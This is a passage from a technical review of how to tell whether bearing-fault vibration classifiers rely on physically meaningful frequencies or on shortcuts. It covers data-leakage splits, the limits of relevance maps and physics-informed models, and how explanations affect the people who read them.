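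Most of these studies aim to show that an explanation makes physical sense, but some of their maps suggest that a network relied on the wrong features. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* shows two maps of the same recording of a real outer-ring fault. The CNN detected the fault, and its map has a clear spike at BPFO. The FCN missed it, and its map highlights several peaks unrelated to BPFO. An engineer would hope to use maps this way, but this is only one recording, and the paper includes no test of whether the FCN would detect the fault with the unrelated peaks removed.

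A map like the FCN's can be evidence against the network or against the explanation method, and researchers who expect agreement may choose the second reading. Chen and colleagues computed several maps of the same segment for a cracked gear tooth. The Fourier map assigned almost no relevance to the carrier frequencies they expected, while the envelope map assigned high relevance to the modulation. They call the Fourier result unreasonable and attribute it to the limits of the method. They may be right, because a Fourier map can miss a response to the timing of the impacts. But if researchers blame the method for every disagreement, they cannot use the maps to detect a network that relies on the wrong cue.

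The healthy CWRU segment is a more serious example. The CS-SHAP map attributed the label "healthy" partly to the absence of ringing at BPFO, which an engineer would also use. It gave similarly high relevance to a steady vibration at 360 Hz, which is not a recognized sign of a healthy bearing. Chen and colleagues counted this as agreement because the vibration was on their list of expected components. They had put it there because it was prominent in the healthy recording.

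## Checking whether the classifier learned the fault or the particular test bearings

A network could use the steady 360 Hz vibration in the healthy CWRU segment to recognize healthy recordings, even if the vibration isn't a sign of health. The collection has only one pair of healthy bearings, recorded in one session, so anything peculiar to those bearings or that session always occurs with the label "healthy". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decisions on a feature that correlates with the label but isn't relevant to the task. This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions of the people questioning it. In an industrial example from the survey, models built to predict the quality of sheet-metal parts from sensor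 data relied on the production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

A network can learn to recognize individual bearings instead of faults, because bearings differ in the shape of their pits and the way they sit in the housing. Chen and colleagues tested CS-SHAP on CWRU data using one defect size at one load. In that dataset, every combination of fault type and size is a separate bearing, so each of their four labels corresponded to a single bearing. Their network labelled every test segment correctly, but a network that had only learned to tell the four bearings apart would have done the same.

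### Three ways to divide the recordings

Vieira and colleagues use "data leakage" to mean false links between inputs and labels that arise from how researchers collect, divide or process their data. In this field, it often comes from how they split the data into training and test sets. In a segment-wise split, researchers cut each recording into short pieces and put some in each set. In a condition-wise split, they test on the same bearings, but at a load or speed left out of training. In a bearing-wise split, they put all of a bearing's recordings in the same set.

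A condition-wise split tests the network at a load that was not in the training set, but the network can still succeed by recognising a bearing it was trained on. After a maintenance crew replaces a worn bearing, the classifier has to classify a bearing that was in neither set. Only a bearing-wise split reproduces this, because it tests the network on bearings left out of training.

Vieira and colleagues searched *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing* for 2025 papers and found 195. They randomly chose ten that trained and tested a classifier on a single data set, and added eight from other journals. Of these 18 papers, eight split their data at random, nine split it by condition, and one didn't explain its split. None described splitting by bearing. All 18 reported results above 94 percent, and five reported 100 percent. The sample is small, but earlier reviews found much the same. One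 judged 40 of 41 CWRU studies open to this kind of bias, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

### A toy example with 48 bearings

Vieira and colleagues demonstrate the effect on simulated data, with 40 samples from each of 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Every sample has 51 features. Three of these average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. Each of the other 48 belongs to one bearing, averages 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest, and is unrelated to faults. All the features contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

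For a new bearing, only the three fault features are useful, and this limits the possible accuracy. The best rule averages them and reports a fault if the result exceeds 0.75, halfway between the two classes. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75}{1/\sqrt{3}}\right)=\Phi(1.30)\approx 0.903$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. No classifier can be right about new bearings more than 90.3 percent of the time on average.

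They trained logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and a small decision tree, which classifies each sample using at most three yes-or-no questions in a row. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above the 90.3 percent ceiling. It can do this by giving a positive weight to each faulty training bearing's identity feature and a negative weight to each healthy one's. The tree can't memorise many bearings with three questions, so it relied more on the fault features. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training set contained at least four bearings, so a researcher who used the leaked test would have chosen the wrong classifier.

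The identity features are easier to learn than a fault feature because they stand out from the noise by 8 standard deviations, compared with 1.5. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that models learn shortcuts partly because the relevant features are often noisier.

### One network, different test bearings

Comparisons on real data give similar results. Rosa and colleagues cite a study of CWRU recordings in which accuracy was 95 percent when the data were split by load but 53 percent when they were split by defect size, so that no faulty bearing appeared in both the training and test sets. But holding out bearings also makes the training data less varied, which alone could lower the network's accuracy.

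Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by training a network once and changing only the test set. They used a convolutional network with a wide first layer, and repeated the experiment with the raw signal, its spectrum and its envelope spectrum as input. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the fault types. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a given fault ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

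The experiment uses data from CWRU, the Paderborn bearings that are healthy or have real damage, and the University of Ottawa. The Ottawa researchers recorded each of 20 bearings once when healthy, once when slightly damaged and once when badly damaged.

| Collection | Test recordings | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
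| CWRU | Same bearings, other loads | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| CWRU | Other bearings | 63.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Paderborn | Later parts of the training recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn | Same bearings, repeat recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn | Same bearings, another condition | 86.9 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| Paderborn | Other bearings | 54.3 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| Ottawa | Later parts of the training recordings | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
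| Ottawa | Partly the same bearings, with worse damage | 90.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ottawa | Other bearings | 87.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 |

On the Paderborn data, the same network with raw input scored 98.6 percent on bearings it had seen in training and 54.3 percent on others, which is hardly better than guessing. Accuracy fell as sharply on the CWRU data, but that test used only defect sizes that were absent from training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar damage.

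The gap is smaller for Ottawa partly because only the badly damaged recordings in that test set came from training bearings, and the rest came from new ones. Recognising a bearing also helps the classifier less in this collection, because each bearing appears both healthy and damaged.

Leakage can also change which input looks best. On the Paderborn data, the spectrum scored 92.3 percent and the envelope spectrum 87.8 percent when the classifier was tested on another operating condition. When it was tested on other bearings, the envelope spectrum scored almost 16 points higher than the spectrum.

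A few Paderborn studies appear to have kept the training and test bearings strictly separate and still reported strong results, including 98.3 percent accuracy in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but couldn't reproduce these results.

### Why the relevance map can look right

In the toy example, a relevance map would expose the shortcut because every bearing has its own identity feature. But a vibration signal has no separate input for the bearing's identity, and the cues that identify a bearing can lie at the same frequencies as those that identify a fault.

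Vieira and colleagues examined a network trained on just three CWRU recordings, one each of an inner-ring, an outer-ring and a ball fault. It perfectly ranked recordings of the same bearings at other loads. On other bearings it scored 94.8 percent for inner-ring faults, 78.7 percent for ball faults and 53.9 percent for outer-ring faults. The 15 internal features with the largest weights for each fault type had similar values in all four recordings of a training bearing, whatever the load. In other bearings with the same fault, the features for inner-ring and outer-ring faults had inconsistent values. The ball-fault features were more consistent, but other kinds of fault also activated them.

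The envelope results suggest that such cues may be in the modulation. With the envelope spectrum as its only input, the CWRU network scored 99.8 percent on familiar bearings and 63.9 percent on others. It didn't have the carrier frequency, so it must have recognised its training bearings by their modulation, which engineers also use to identify the fault. The standard signal model shows how the network could have used BPFO and its multiples to do this, but the result doesn't prove that it did, since the envelope spectrum also contains other peaks.

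If the ringing after each impact decays with a time constant $\tau$, and impacts occur at the fault frequency $f$, the $k$-th multiple of $f$ in the envelope spectrum has an amplitude proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi k f\tau)^2}}$$

For the simulated fault, with 110 impacts per second and a $\tau$ of 1.1 milliseconds, the peak at the second multiple is 69 percent as high as the peak at the first. If the ringing lasted twice as long, the ratio would fall to 57 percent. The ratio therefore depends on how the structure around the bearing damps vibration, and in a real bearing it could also depend on the shape of the pit.

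Suppose the only outer-ring bearing in the training set has a ratio of 0.69, and the network learns to report an outer-ring fault whenever the ratio is close to that. Its output depends only on the peaks at BPFO and twice BPFO, so a faithful relevance map would put all its weight on those peaks, giving an IAS of 1. The network would also respond as hoped if an engineer deleted the modulation or moved the impacts to 94 Hz, because either edit removes the peaks. But it would miss the same fault in a bearing with a ratio of 0.57.

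A classifier can also use the resonance band to recognize a particular bearing rather than the fault. In Chen and colleagues' outer-ring example, CS-SHAP highlighted 3.4 kHz ringing that restarts at BPFO, which an engineer would accept as a sign of the fault. But the data included only one outer-ring bearing, so the network could not learn whether the 3.4 kHz resonance belongs to the fault, the housing or that particular bearing.

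An engineer could check whether the classifier learned the fault or the particular test bearings by extending the simulated-impact test. They would vary the carrier frequency, the decay time and the relative strength of successive impacts, rather than copying the first two from the training recordings. A network that learned the fault should keep detecting it throughout the range found in real bearings. That range is seldom known, so testing on recordings of other bearings is more direct when such recordings exist.

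### Whether the expert's input helps

If networks pick up cues to a bearing's identity from the raw signal, giving them the engineer's envelope spectrum instead might prevent some of this. Vieira and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, tuning the settings for each input and averaging the AUROC over 100 bearing-wise splits. They also trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on expert-chosen features: five simple statistics of the signal, such as kurtosis, and the heights of the first five multiples of each fault frequency in the envelope spectrum. The last column shows results for a dataset from Hanoi.

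| Classifier and input | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw signal | 63.2 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 76.9 |
| Network, spectrum | 70.9 | 63.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| Network, envelope spectrum | 74.5 | 79.6 | 89.9 | 74.3 |
| Random forest, expert features | 85.1 | 69.8 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

The envelope spectrum was the network's best input on CWRU and Paderborn, where it was 11 and 24 points better than the raw signal, respectively. It was the worst of the three inputs on Ottawa, though the differences there are smaller than the typical variation between splits. On Hanoi it came second to the raw signal.

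One likely reason is the variety of the training data. The Ottawa training sets contained 24 combinations of a bearing and a level of damage, compared with 12 faulty bearings for CWRU and seven for Paderborn. A network trained on many examples can learn which features carry over from one bearing to the next, so the engineer's choice of input adds less. Vieira and colleagues found that scores rose on all four collections as they added training bearings. On Ottawa they kept the total amount of training the same, so the improvement there came from the variety.

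Even where the envelope spectrum helped, the classifier still raised far too many false alarms to be usable. With the threshold set to detect 90 percent of the faults in the Paderborn data, it would falsely report an inner-ring fault in 24 percent of the recordings without one, and an outer-ring fault in 60 percent of the recordings without one.

### The 360 Hz line

According to Chen and colleagues' Fourier and time-frequency maps, the network based the CWRU label "healthy" mainly on the steady vibration at 360 Hz, a cue that an engineer can investigate in detail.

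They identify the line as the number of balls times the shaft frequency, and give the number of balls as 12. At 30 revolutions per second, this is indeed 360 Hz. But BPFO and BPFI should add up to the same figure, and the values in their table give

$$107.55+162.45=270=9\times30$$

The bearing has nine balls, so the frequency described would be 270 Hz. The formulas don't predict a line at 360 Hz for this bearing, healthy or damaged.

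Chen and colleagues offer no other explanation, and the line's origin remains unclear, but the recordings could help narrow it down. The shaft slows as the load rises, so a vibration at 12 times the shaft frequency would fall from 359 to 344 Hz. A line that stayed at 360 Hz would have to come from something that doesn't turn with the shaft, possibly electrical interference, because 360 Hz is six times the US mains frequency of 60 Hz. One second of signal is enough to distinguish these two cases.

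The sampling rate also needs checking. Rosa and colleagues could obtain the healthy recordings only at 48,000 samples per second, but Chen and colleagues describe all their segments as sampled at 12,000. If Chen and colleagues' software read the healthy file without converting it, every frequency in that file would appear at a quarter of its true value, and the line would really be at 1,440 Hz. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and anyone can check the published code.

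Wherever the line comes from, the data can't show that it is a sign of health, because they include only one pair of healthy bearings. Rosa and colleagues point out that any split of that pair's recordings into training and test sets leaks, since the same bearings appear in both. Vieira and colleagues excluded those recordings and took their healthy examples from motors with a fault at one end and a healthy bearing at the other, recorded by the sensor at the healthy end. They trained on the healthy bearing from one end of the motor and tested on the one from the other end.

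An engineer can test whether the classifier depends on the spectral line by filtering the line out of a healthy recording and checking whether the "healthy" score falls. They can also add the line to a recording of a damaged bearing. If the label changes to "healthy", the classifier could miss damage on any machine that vibrates at that frequency.

### Shortcuts that relevance maps have exposed

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran both of these tests on photograph classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used LRP to compare two classifiers that both did well on a standard collection of 9,963 images. For a picture of a horse, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The map of the other classifier, an older type, highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth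 of the horse pictures contained such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting it out lowered the older classifier's "horse" score considerably but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

The tag was easy to spot because it was text in the corner of the image, separate from the horse. In a signal, whether a shortcut is noticeable can depend on whether the map shows relevance over time or over frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues explained a network that sorts heartbeats in an electrocardiogram into five types with 95.3 percent accuracy. For a normal beat, the map over time suggested that the network relied on the sharp spike a cardiologist would examine. The map over frequency assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the signal's average level. Frequency zero had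 the highest score in 44.3 percent of the test beats, and they conclude that the network relied on a shortcut. However, LRP tends to follow the largest components of its input, so the evidence would be stronger if subtracting the average changed the network's labels.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

The neural network in the photograph study also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they examined maps for all 20 image categories by hand. They then grouped the maps automatically by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and the aeroplane pictures fell into clearly separate groups. In one group, the network was relying on the strips added at the edges to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. Filling the strips differently had a strong effect on the network's output.

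Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difficulty systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in training images, so they knew which models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. Relevance maps, concept activation and methods that rank the training examples were all ineffective, especially for cues without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Relevance maps also sometimes marked a planted cue as relevant in models that didn't use it.

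The traits that distinguish one bearing from another, such as a slightly longer decay or a different noise level, have no obvious place in a spectrum where they would look odd to a reader. The false alarms also mean that high relevance at 360 Hz doesn't by itself prove that the network uses the line at that frequency.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure this that works for every type of explanation. More recent work suggests that the result can depend on how carefully the method fits its explanation to the model. *Learn to Rank* (2026) retrained an image classifier after adding a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. It then explained the retrained classifier using a second network that had been trained to produce maps for the original version.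 The first map highlighted ordinary features of the class, as an expert would expect. The circle appeared only as the method used the retrained classifier to refine the map over up to five steps.

Comparing many maps at once can make an unsuspected cue easier to find. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most shortcut checks examine one image at a time, and proposes statistical tests over a whole data set. SpRAy also compares many maps, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that it performs poorly when the features are complex or one group has very few examples. The second limitation could matter for bearing data, where the most informative group may be a single bearing.

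Vibration researchers usually know which bearing each recording came from. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses known attributes of this kind to locate shortcuts in images. An engineer could group the relevance maps for one fault type and see whether the groups correspond to individual bearings. Grouping the signals' spectra the same way would provide a control, because maps that merely reflect differences between the signals would also separate by bearing. If the maps separate much more clearly than the spectra, the classifier has probably learned to treat each bearing separately.

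### Shortcuts that survive a bearing-wise split

Using different bearings for training and testing doesn't remove a cue that all the faulty bearings share. Vieira and colleagues give the example of interference that appears in every faulty recording and no healthy ones. A network could use this interference to label new bearings correctly, as long as they came from the same collection.

Medical speech recordings show that a classifier can score well on people it was not trained on without learning the condition it is meant to detect. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections used to study conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. They put each speaker in either the training set or the test set, never both, as a bearing-wise split does with bearings. They then trained classifiers on only the parts of the recordings in which nobody was speaking.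 On TORGO, a collection for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, the F1 score was 0.90 with silence and 0.82 with the full recordings, even though silence should contain almost no information about a speech disorder. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so about three were left for testing and the exact scores mean little. On some other collections, classifiers did clearly worse with silence than with speech.

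Shapley values for TORGO pointed to loudness, which depends partly on the distance to the microphone. This looked like the shortcut, so Jouaiti and Ma adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness. The score for silence was still 0.92, and other features now had the highest Shapley values, so the recordings contained other cues that worked just as well.

An engineer could run a similar test on bearings by deleting the modulation at BPFO, BPFI and their multiples from every recording and training a new network on what remains. The engineer would then have little basis for telling an inner-ring fault from an outer-ring one. If the new network could still tell them apart on bearings it wasn't trained on, the recordings would have to contain some other cue to the label. This would show that the cue was available, but not that the original network used it. Jouaiti and Ma make the same reservation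 about their own results.

Vieira and colleagues recommend dividing the data by whole machines, not just by bearing, if the classifier will run on machines that weren't in the training data. On a large machine with many sensors, they suggest keeping neighbouring sensors in the same set, because each one also picks up vibration from the bearings next to it. A high score on a new machine is good evidence that what the classifier learned isn't tied to one test rig. However, the classifier may do badly because the new machine vibrates differently, so a low score doesn't prove that it used a shortcut.

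## Deciding what agreement entitles one to claim

Suppose a classifier has passed every test so far. Its maps for outer-ring faults put most of their weight on BPFO and its multiples, the agreement score beats all the controls, and deleting the modulation at BPFO lowers the output. It is tempting to conclude that the model thinks like an engineer, but that phrase runs together at least six claims:

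- The relevance map gives weight to the expert's frequencies.
- The classifier's output depends on those frequencies.
- The output depends on little else.
- The classifier combines the frequencies as an expert would.
- The classifier will recognize the same fault on another machine.
- An operator can rely on it in service.

### What each claim needs

An agreement score well above its controls supports only the claim that the map highlights the frequencies the expert uses. A map can highlight peaks in the signal regardless of what the classifier relies on, so to show that the output depends on those frequencies, the engineer has to alter the signal at those frequencies and measure how the output changes.

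A classifier can depend on both BPFO and something else. Suppose the score for "outer-ring fault" is $3p+4q$, where $p$ is the strength of the modulation at BPFO and $q$ is the strength of a hum from a pump that happened to run during all the faulty recordings. The classifier reports a fault when the score exceeds 3.5. In the faulty recordings, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the score is 7. An attribution map with a zero baseline puts 43 percent of its weight on BPFO, and deleting the modulation lowers the score by 3, so the classifier does use BPFO. But on a machine without the pump, the same fault scores only 3 and the classifier misses it.

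To find out whether the classifier depends on little besides the modulation, the engineer has to leave the modulation alone and change everything else that might indicate the label, such as hums, the noise level and the carrier frequency. This tests only the properties the engineer thought of changing, so the conclusion is always provisional.

Even a classifier that uses only the expert's frequencies may use them differently. Strong sidebands around BPFO make an engineer doubt that the outer ring is damaged, but a classifier that adds points for every peak in that region would become more confident that it is. The engineer can check for this by adding the main peak and the sidebands to a spectrum, first separately and then together.

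Experts also use information that the classifier never receives. *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis* (2021) describes how analysts labelled bearings in wind turbine generators. They had three to five years of history for each turbine, with two recordings a day, and could inspect trends, wind speed, electrical power and averages of many spectra. They also knew which bearings had been replaced. The classifier received single recordings of 1.28 seconds, so it could at best reproduce one step of the analysts' reasoning.

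Extending the claim to another machine is harder still, because the expert relies on a formula whose value in hertz changes from machine to machine. At 30 revolutions per second, BPFO is 107.5 Hz for the CWRU bearing and 91.6 Hz for the Paderborn bearing. A network that has learned to detect 107.5 Hz uses the same frequency as the expert on the first machine but would miss the fault on the second. An expert would recalculate the frequency from the new bearing's geometry, but a network that receives only the vibration signal can't.

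Only tests on other machines can support this claim, and the usual datasets seldom allow them. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), which tests a diagnosis method on several datasets, states these limits unusually openly. Its CWRU test covers only changes in operating conditions. In the HUST data, each new bearing also has a new geometry, so the test can't separate the two effects. For recordings from a test rig in Ottawa, it cautions that near-perfect scores don't establish transfer to an independent machine.

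Even a classifier that works on other machines may raise too many false alarms for an operator to rely on it. Suppose it detects 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy bearings. If half the bearings in a test set are damaged, 95 percent of its alarms are correct, but in a plant where one bearing in a hundred is damaged, only 15 percent of its alarms are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of inspections and missed faults, which a relevance map does not show.

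An operator could also reasonably rely on a classifier without knowing which frequencies it uses, if it had a long record of correct diagnoses on many similar machines. Agreement with an expert matters most when no such record exists, as is usual with a new classifier.

### How far agreement should change an engineer's mind

Call a classifier sound if it responds to the rate of the impacts in a way that carries over to other bearings. Suppose an engineer thinks, before seeing any map, that a classifier is equally likely to be sound or to rely on a shortcut. Suppose also that 90 percent of sound classifiers would show good agreement, but so would 60 percent of shortcut classifiers, because maps tend to follow the signal. Then

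$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.60$$

Agreement has raised the engineer's confidence that the classifier is sound only from 50 to 60 percent. If controls reduced the share of shortcut classifiers that pass from 60 to 10 percent, agreement would raise that confidence to 90 percent. Without the controls, increasing the share of sound classifiers that pass from 90 to 100 percent would raise it to only 62.5 percent. The engineer therefore gains much more from making shortcut classifiers fail the test than from helping more sound ones pass.

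The conclusion also depends on how likely the engineer thought the classifier was to be sound before checking for agreement. Since most published tests in this field let networks recognize bearings they were trained on, an engineer might assume that only one classifier in five is sound. Agreement then raises the probability that the classifier is sound from 20 percent to 27 percent without controls, or to 69 percent with them.

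Repeating a weak test with four explanation methods adds less evidence than four independent tests would, because the methods all explain the same network on the same recordings. If one map follows the signal's peaks, the others may well do so too. If agreement from one method raises the probability that the classifier relies on the expert's features from 50 to 60 percent, agreement from four independent methods would raise it to 84 percent. The right figure for these four could be close to 60 percent.

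The calculation also treats all shortcuts alike, although a test that detects one kind may not detect another. A classifier that measures only carrier energy should fail the controls, but one that recognizes its training bearings by the relative heights of the peaks at BPFO and its multiples should pass them, because it uses those peaks. The table starts with half the classifiers sound and a quarter using each of these two shortcuts.

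| Kind of classifier | At the start | Passes agreement with controls | Probability after passing | Does well on new bearings | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | 64% | 80% | 91% |
| Uses carrier energy | 25% | 10% | 4% | 50% | 3% |
| Recognizes bearings by peaks at BPFO | 25% | 90% | 32% | 10% | 6% |

After the agreement test, the engineer can almost rule out that the classifier relies on carrier energy, but there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that it recognizes individual bearings. Testing it on new bearings reduces that uncertainty, while producing more maps would not.

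These rates are invented for illustration. An engineer could estimate some of them by training, say, 20 networks on simulated data in which only the carrier frequency distinguishes the classes. The fraction that pass the agreement test would estimate the test's false-positive rate for that kind of shortcut.

### Whether to choose the model that agrees

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* makes the best-developed case for using agreement to choose a model. It argues that a trustworthy classifier should use the classic symptoms to detect every fault that has them, and should also do well on faults that experts can't detect. Among classifiers that perform about equally well, an engineer should therefore prefer the one that agrees most closely with the expert on faults that the expert can detect.

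Agreement with the expert is a sensible tie-break. If two networks are equally accurate and need the same resources to run, choosing the one that agrees better loses nothing on average, even if agreement has no bearing on future performance. The choice does harm only if networks that agree better tend to transfer worse, which could happen if they are tied to one value of BPFO and the new machine has another.

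However, two networks that tie at 99 percent on familiar bearings can differ greatly on new ones, so an engineer who has recordings of new bearings should use those to choose between them. The paper also goes beyond breaking ties when it says that its scores validate trustworthiness and successfully anticipate how well a model generalizes, but its three networks are too few to support those claims.

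In their 2026 framework for physically verifiable diagnosis, Chen and colleagues object that experts have to judge relevance maps by eye. A reference set written in advance addresses much of this objection by replacing inspection with a calculation. Interpreting the result still requires judgment, though, because theory gives BPFO in hertz but not the share of relevance that a good classifier should place there.

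For their own check, Chen and colleagues instead compare the network's predicted fault frequency with the theoretical one. On Paderborn data, the two were within 5 Hz of each other for 79 percent of the fault diagnoses, and only 0.03 percent of those diagnoses were wrong. Where the difference exceeded 20 Hz, 15 percent were wrong. They suggest sending a diagnosis to an expert if the difference exceeds 10 Hz. By their figures, the expert would review 11 percent of the fault diagnoses, including 216 of the 230 wrong ones.

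This is useful evidence about which diagnoses to doubt, and it is easier to act on than a relevance map. But the check doesn't cover the 182 damaged segments that the network labelled as healthy, which Chen and colleagues consider the most serious kind of error. For most of the inner-ring faults it misclassified, the network also predicted a frequency near the shaft frequency, the value it had learned for healthy bearings, so both outputs were wrong together. The test segments also came from bearings used in training, and all the damage was artificial. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim for the check, since an ambiguous signal could make both outputs wrong. The check may therefore help an operator decide when to rely on the classifier without showing how the classifier works.

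### Building the physics into the model

Instead of training a network freely and explaining it afterwards, a designer can try to build in the expert's knowledge from the start. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, review 212 studies of this approach and distinguish three main ways of doing it. The designer can choose training data that contain the physics, such as simulated faults. They can restrict the network's design so that it can represent only functions that obey a physical rule, which is a hard constraint. Or they can change the training process so that it favours such functions, which is a soft constraint. A typical soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss:

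$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda L_{\text{physics}}$$

The penalty $L_{\text{physics}}$ grows when the network breaks the rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters compared with wrong labels.

A soft constraint doesn't guarantee that the network uses the physics. Suppose the penalty applies whenever stronger modulation at BPFO lowers the score for "outer-ring fault". A network whose score doesn't depend on BPFO at all is never penalized, so it can still use a shortcut. Training a network to predict the fault frequency as a second output has a similar weakness, because the predicted label need not depend on that output.

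A designer could even penalize relevance maps during training when they depart from the expert's frequencies. Good agreement would then be weak evidence that the classifier is sound, because training would push both sound classifiers and classifiers that rely on shortcuts towards maps that match the expert's frequencies. The engineer would have to rely on other tests.

Hard constraints on a classifier's inputs can guarantee more. If a classifier receives only the heights of the peaks at BPFO and BPFI, its design ensures that the output depends on little else. It can't respond to a hum at 360 Hz, for example, however well the hum predicts the label. But it can still combine the two heights badly or set its threshold to suit one test rig. Networks that received only the envelope spectrum still did much worse on new bearings than on familiar ones. A classifier restricted to the two peaks also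 can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in them.

Braun and colleagues found that the studies of physics-informed models consistently reported better predictions than those of conventional models. That is a good reason to try the approach, although most of the solutions were specific to one problem. Braun and colleagues also concluded that some claimed improvements in generalization, causal reasoning and interpretability lack sufficient evidence. A physics-informed classifier therefore needs the same tests on new bearings and machines as any other classifier.

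### What disagreement can mean

Suppose a classifier correctly reports an outer-ring fault in a CWRU bearing, but its map puts most of the weight on a peak at 250 Hz in the envelope spectrum, which isn't in the reference set. An engineer who suspects a shortcut should first check that the map is right. If removing the modulation at 250 Hz barely changes the output, the map is wrong and the disagreement isn't evidence about the classifier.

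If the output does fall, the next step is to look for the peak on other machines. A peak that accompanies the damage on only one test rig is probably a shortcut. If it also appears with damaged bearings on other machines, but not with healthy ones, the expert's list may be incomplete. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) notes that some bearing faults don't show the classic frequencies, and therefore also uses general measures of the signal such as kurtosis. An analyst may be able to explain the peak at once. If nobody can explain it and it still identifies damage on other machines, the classifier may have found a real sign of the fault that experts don't know about.

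A classifier that outperforms the expert must use different evidence or combine it differently, because otherwise it would give the same answers. On real damage at the training speed, the convolutional network in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* found 95.6 percent of the faulty segments and the threshold rule found 75.1 percent. So in at least a fifth of all the faulty segments, the network detected the fault and the rule missed it. Full agreement with the rule on those segments would have been a bad sign, because the rule found too little energy at BPFO to raise an alarm.

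The network's better performance shows that it does something different from the expert, but the difference may be in how it weighs the same peaks rather than in which frequencies it uses. The network had also trained on all the healthy bearings in the test, so it could have reported a fault whenever a recording didn't resemble one of them. The engineer still has to find out whether its method would work elsewhere.

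An agreement score penalizes a map for every such difference, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls unfair when the map is correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which concerns the explanations language models give of their own answers, says that some tasks have several valid explanations, so a single human explanation shouldn't be the definitive standard. This applies to vibration analysis when two competent analysts would list different harmonics or carrier bands. It applies less to BPFO itself, because its value follows from the bearing's geometry.

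### How explanations affect the people who read them

Researchers often give trust as the reason for explaining a classifier. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 102 papers, cites a definition by which trust is achieved once a model can effectively explain its decisions to a person. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) considers plausibility a proper aim of an explanation, partly because people accept plausible explanations more readily. Plausibility is a fair aim if the explanation is also faithful and the diagnosis is right, but an explanation that highlights a clean line at BPFO could persuade an engineer just as well when the diagnosis is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

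Experiments show that explanations can help people catch a model's mistakes but also make them miss some. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in pictures of electronic products. Every worker saw a quality score from an AI system, and some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the system's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for the others. They also accepted more of its correct predictions.

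In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The heatmaps again improved overall accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but radiologists overruled only 50.8 percent of the wrong predictions with them, compared with 57.7 percent without. One possible reason for the difference is that a factory worker can compare the marked component with a picture of a faultless product, whereas a shadow on a lung is harder to judge even when a heatmap marks it. A peak at BPFO falls between the two in difficulty. An engineer can easily confirm that the peak is there, but its presence in the signal doesn't show that the classifier used it.

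Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested what happens when an AI system's explanation is wrong. Thirty volunteers looked for a faulty bar in pictures of chocolate moulds, with help from a simulated system. In their second experiment, a box around the faulty bar cut errors from 32.7 to 1.9 percent. When the system correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact bar, errors rose from 29.3 to 54.1 percent. Eye tracking showed that the volunteers spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

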